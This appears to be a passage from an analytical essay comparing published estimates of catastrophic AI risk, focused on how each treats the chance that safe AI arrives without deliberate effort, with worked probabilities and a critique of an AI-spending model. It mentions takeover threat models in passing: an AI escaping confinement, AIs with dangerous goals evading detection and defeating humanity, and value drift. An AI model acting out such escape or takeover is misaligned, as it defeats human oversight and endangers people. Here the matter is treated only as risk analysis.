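Leaving out the possibility that friendly AI arrives without deliberate effort would overstate the risk by about 5% on Bostrom's arguments. On Goertzel's, it would double the estimated risk, from 10% to 20%, and double the estimated value of trying to give the AI safe goals, from 15 points to 30. Even with the possibility included, trying is worth more on Goertzel's arguments than on Bostrom's, because Bostrom's imply that it usually fails.

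In this model, q doesn't affect the choice between other safety measures. Strict confinement, for example, makes escape harder but may give the AI less chance to learn human values. If confinement cut the chance of escape from 51% to 40%, it would reduce the total risk only if the chance of failing to give the AI safe goals stayed below about 70%. The chance that the AI improves its own goals doesn't change that limit, because the model multiplies the risk with confinement and the risk without it by the same number.

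The simple multiplication leaves out the possibility that an AI that began with good values might drift away from them. Baum and colleagues note that this could happen if superintelligent minds do converge on universal values, and Goertzel himself says that those values might allow things we would find abhorrent. If convergence were certain and had a 50% chance of leading somewhere acceptable, the same process that gives q its value would make human attempts to set the AI's goals useless. The risk on Goertzel's arguments would then be 25%, not 10%.

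Baum and colleagues say they made these estimates with little effort and that many could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. Their best reason for publishing them was that breaking the risk into parts lets people see where they disagree. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, points out that there is little empirical evidence on catastrophic AI risk and recommends ways to handle the uncertainty that don't require a single probability. One simple way is to try a wide range of values for q and see whether the decision changes.

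### Conditional claims and comparisons of difficulty

Karnofsky and Cotra's claim about a world without countermeasures is itself a judgement about q in that world, so a high q would contradict the claim rather than rescale it. They consider such a world because doing so shows what would need to be prevented.

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) includes the premise that it will be much harder to build aligned systems than misaligned ones that are still attractive to use. He doesn't assume that disaster is certain without deliberate effort, but he also doesn't treat friendly AI arriving without such effort as a separate possibility.

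If ordinary development produces aligned AI only some of the time, the premise that aligned AI is harder to build may or may not hold, depending on how sure developers need to be. For example, product training might produce an aligned AI in 70% of cases, with nobody able to tell which. A company content with 70% needs no extra work, so aligned AI is no harder for it to build. A company that wants to be 99.9% sure may need years of research.

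A higher q makes the premise less likely, which lowers the estimated risk. For example, if a reader gives the premise a 60% chance and all the others together a 20% chance, the risk is 12%. Cutting the 60% to 30% lowers the risk to 6%, which is still large. The conclusion reverses only if the premise is almost certainly false. The comparison is useful because a company with an attractive product ready to sell has to decide whether to delay it for safety, even though its rivals may not wait.

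Alex Bates's essay "Dissolving AI Risk" concerns uncertainty about the numbers in such a calculation, which can make the typical risk very different from the average. Suppose a disaster happens only if two independent things go wrong, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 90% or 10%. The risk is then 81% in a quarter of cases, 9% in half of them and 1% in the remaining quarter. In three-quarters of cases it is 9% or less, but the average is 25%. Someone who says that AI will probably be fairly safe could be right, but an expected-value calculation should still use 25%.

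### Stories in which humanity survives

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start with an argument for disaster and look for ways it could fail. (Cappelen and Hawthorne also helped to write the argument about the doomed climber.) The argument has two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity. They describe four ways to survive:

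- Scientific obstacles prevent AI from becoming powerful enough.
- People ban the research that would make it powerful enough.
- AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals don't lead it to destroy us.
- AI has dangerous goals, but people can reliably detect and disable it.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. The risk is about 66% if each chance is 10%, and one in 10,000 if each is 90%.

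In a reply, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh describes this approach as first assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then asking what might save us. The approach still allows for success without deliberate effort, because the survival story about the AI's goals would include an AI that cared only about obscure mathematics and left people alone, or one that learned good values from human writing.

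Cappelen and colleagues don't distinguish between goals that are safe through luck and goals that are safe because researchers worked on them. As a result, their estimate of the total risk doesn't show how much effort achieves. For someone who gives each survival story a 50% chance, the total risk is 6.25%. Without bans, human oversight or work on AI's goals, it would rise to 25% if those goals would be safe half the time anyway, and to 50% if they would never be safe. Deliberate effort therefore lowers the risk by about 19 percentage points in the first case and 44 in the second, although the total risk with effort is the same in both.

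Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, say at least 5%. A plausible q can reverse this conclusion, depending on someone's other beliefs. The risk falls to 1.25% if the person who gives each story a 50% chance raises the chance of safe goals to 90%, but it is still about 7% if a pessimist who gives each story 10% makes the same change.

Cappelen and colleagues also offer reasons to doubt that AI's goals will be safe. Companies will train AIs to compete on behalf of some people against others, AIs and people will want the same resources, and there is little reason to trust present training methods. They also argue that if an AI harmlessly flew off into space, companies would build another that was more useful to them. One lucky result is therefore not enough, especially when the question is survival over thousands of years.

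Their best reason for starting from the assumption of disaster is that it makes optimists explain how humanity will survive. It is fair to ask for that explanation, but an optimist's failure to provide one doesn't make disaster likely. An optimist could equally ask pessimists to explain each step by which an AI would come to have dangerous goals, escape notice and defeat humanity.

A high q also weakens the case for one of their suggestions. They think accidents may persuade people to ban dangerous research, so safety work that prevents small accidents could make a ban less likely. For the person who gives each story 50%, raising the chance of a ban by ten percentage points lowers the risk by 1.25 points. If AI's goals have a 90% chance of being safe, the same change lowers the risk by only 0.25 points, and a ban would still deprive people of the benefits of powerful AI.

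Vredenburgh raises a different problem, that AI might cause a catastrophe without ever becoming extremely powerful. As companies, governments and armies connect more AI systems to one another, society could gradually become fragile, much as banks did before the financial crisis. An estimate of the chance that a single AI has good values doesn't cover this danger.

### Starting from a 99% chance of survival

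In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Jones (2025) gives unaided survival a much higher probability than any of these analyses do. He asks what share of its income a society should spend to reduce the risk. His main example assumes that if society spends nothing on prevention, it faces a single 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years, and so has a 99% chance of surviving unaided.

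Spending can remove at most half of this 1%, and each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. Spending a whole year's national income (GDP) would remove half of what spending can remove. Jones gives no weight to future generations in the main example, so his case depends on how much people value their own lives. American government agencies typically value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the average annual income of about $85,000.

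His March 2025 draft concludes that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. The figure falls to 8.3% if the starting risk is 0.5%, and to zero if it is 0.1%.

These figures seem inconsistent. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. According to the draft, it would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The cause is probably a mismatch of units. The draft appears to measure the value of a life in years of income but the spending in ten-year blocks, which understates the spending by a factor of ten.

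If so, each of these answers belongs to a starting risk ten times higher:

| Spending per year | Starting risk in the draft | Starting risk with matching units |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1% | 1% |
| 8.3% of GDP | 0.5% | 5% |
| 15.8% of GDP | 1% | 10% |

The unaided chance, q, then matters much more than the draft implies. With matching units and Jones's other assumptions, spending is worthwhile only when the starting risk is above about 2.4%, that is, when q is below about 97.6%. With his own figure of 99% for q, society should spend nothing if it counts only people now alive. If it gives future generations twice the weight of the present one, as Jones does in another example, the risk threshold falls to about 0.8%, and some spending is worthwhile again.

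In his later book chapter, Jones keeps the broad claim that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the cases he considers. In the main example with matching units, justifying that much would require a starting risk of about 2.6%. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate was higher, at 5% or 10% depending on the question. Those researchers presumably expected some safety work to continue, so their estimates for a world without it should be higher still.

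Jones chose 1% as a cautious figure, to show that the case for spending doesn't depend on alarming forecasts or concern for the distant future. This is sensible, but the figure still has to be high enough to justify the spending. The 1% also includes the risk of deliberate misuse, such as terrorists using AI to design a virus. A perfectly obedient AI could help with that, so the remaining 99% is not the chance that AI will have good values.

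### How the analyses compare

The table shows the baseline and the unaided chance in each analysis, along with what happens to the conclusion when q changes.

| Analysis | Baseline | Unaided chance | Effect of q on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The winning team takes no precautions | Zero | The risk may rise or fall, but reducing rivalry still helps while teams take some precautions |
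| Karnofsky and Cotra | No specific countermeasures | Below 50% (Karnofsky) | A high q contradicts the conclusion |
| Barrett and Baum | No containment and no attempt to make goals safe | Possible, but with no number | There is no numerical conclusion to change |
| Baum and colleagues | The same | 5% on Bostrom's arguments, 50% on Goertzel's, 9.5% combined | Rescales the risk and the value of making goals safe |
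| Carlsmith | Ordinary development, compared with the extra work that alignment needs | Not separate from the premise about difficulty | Rescales the risk unless the premise is almost certainly false |
| Cappelen and colleagues | Not stated, because luck and effort are combined | Part of the chance that AI's goals are safe | Can bring the risk below 5% if other safeguards are also fairly likely to work |
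| Jones | No spending on reducing the risk | 99% chance of survival | Reverses the case for spending above about 99.8% in the draft, or 97.6% with matching units |
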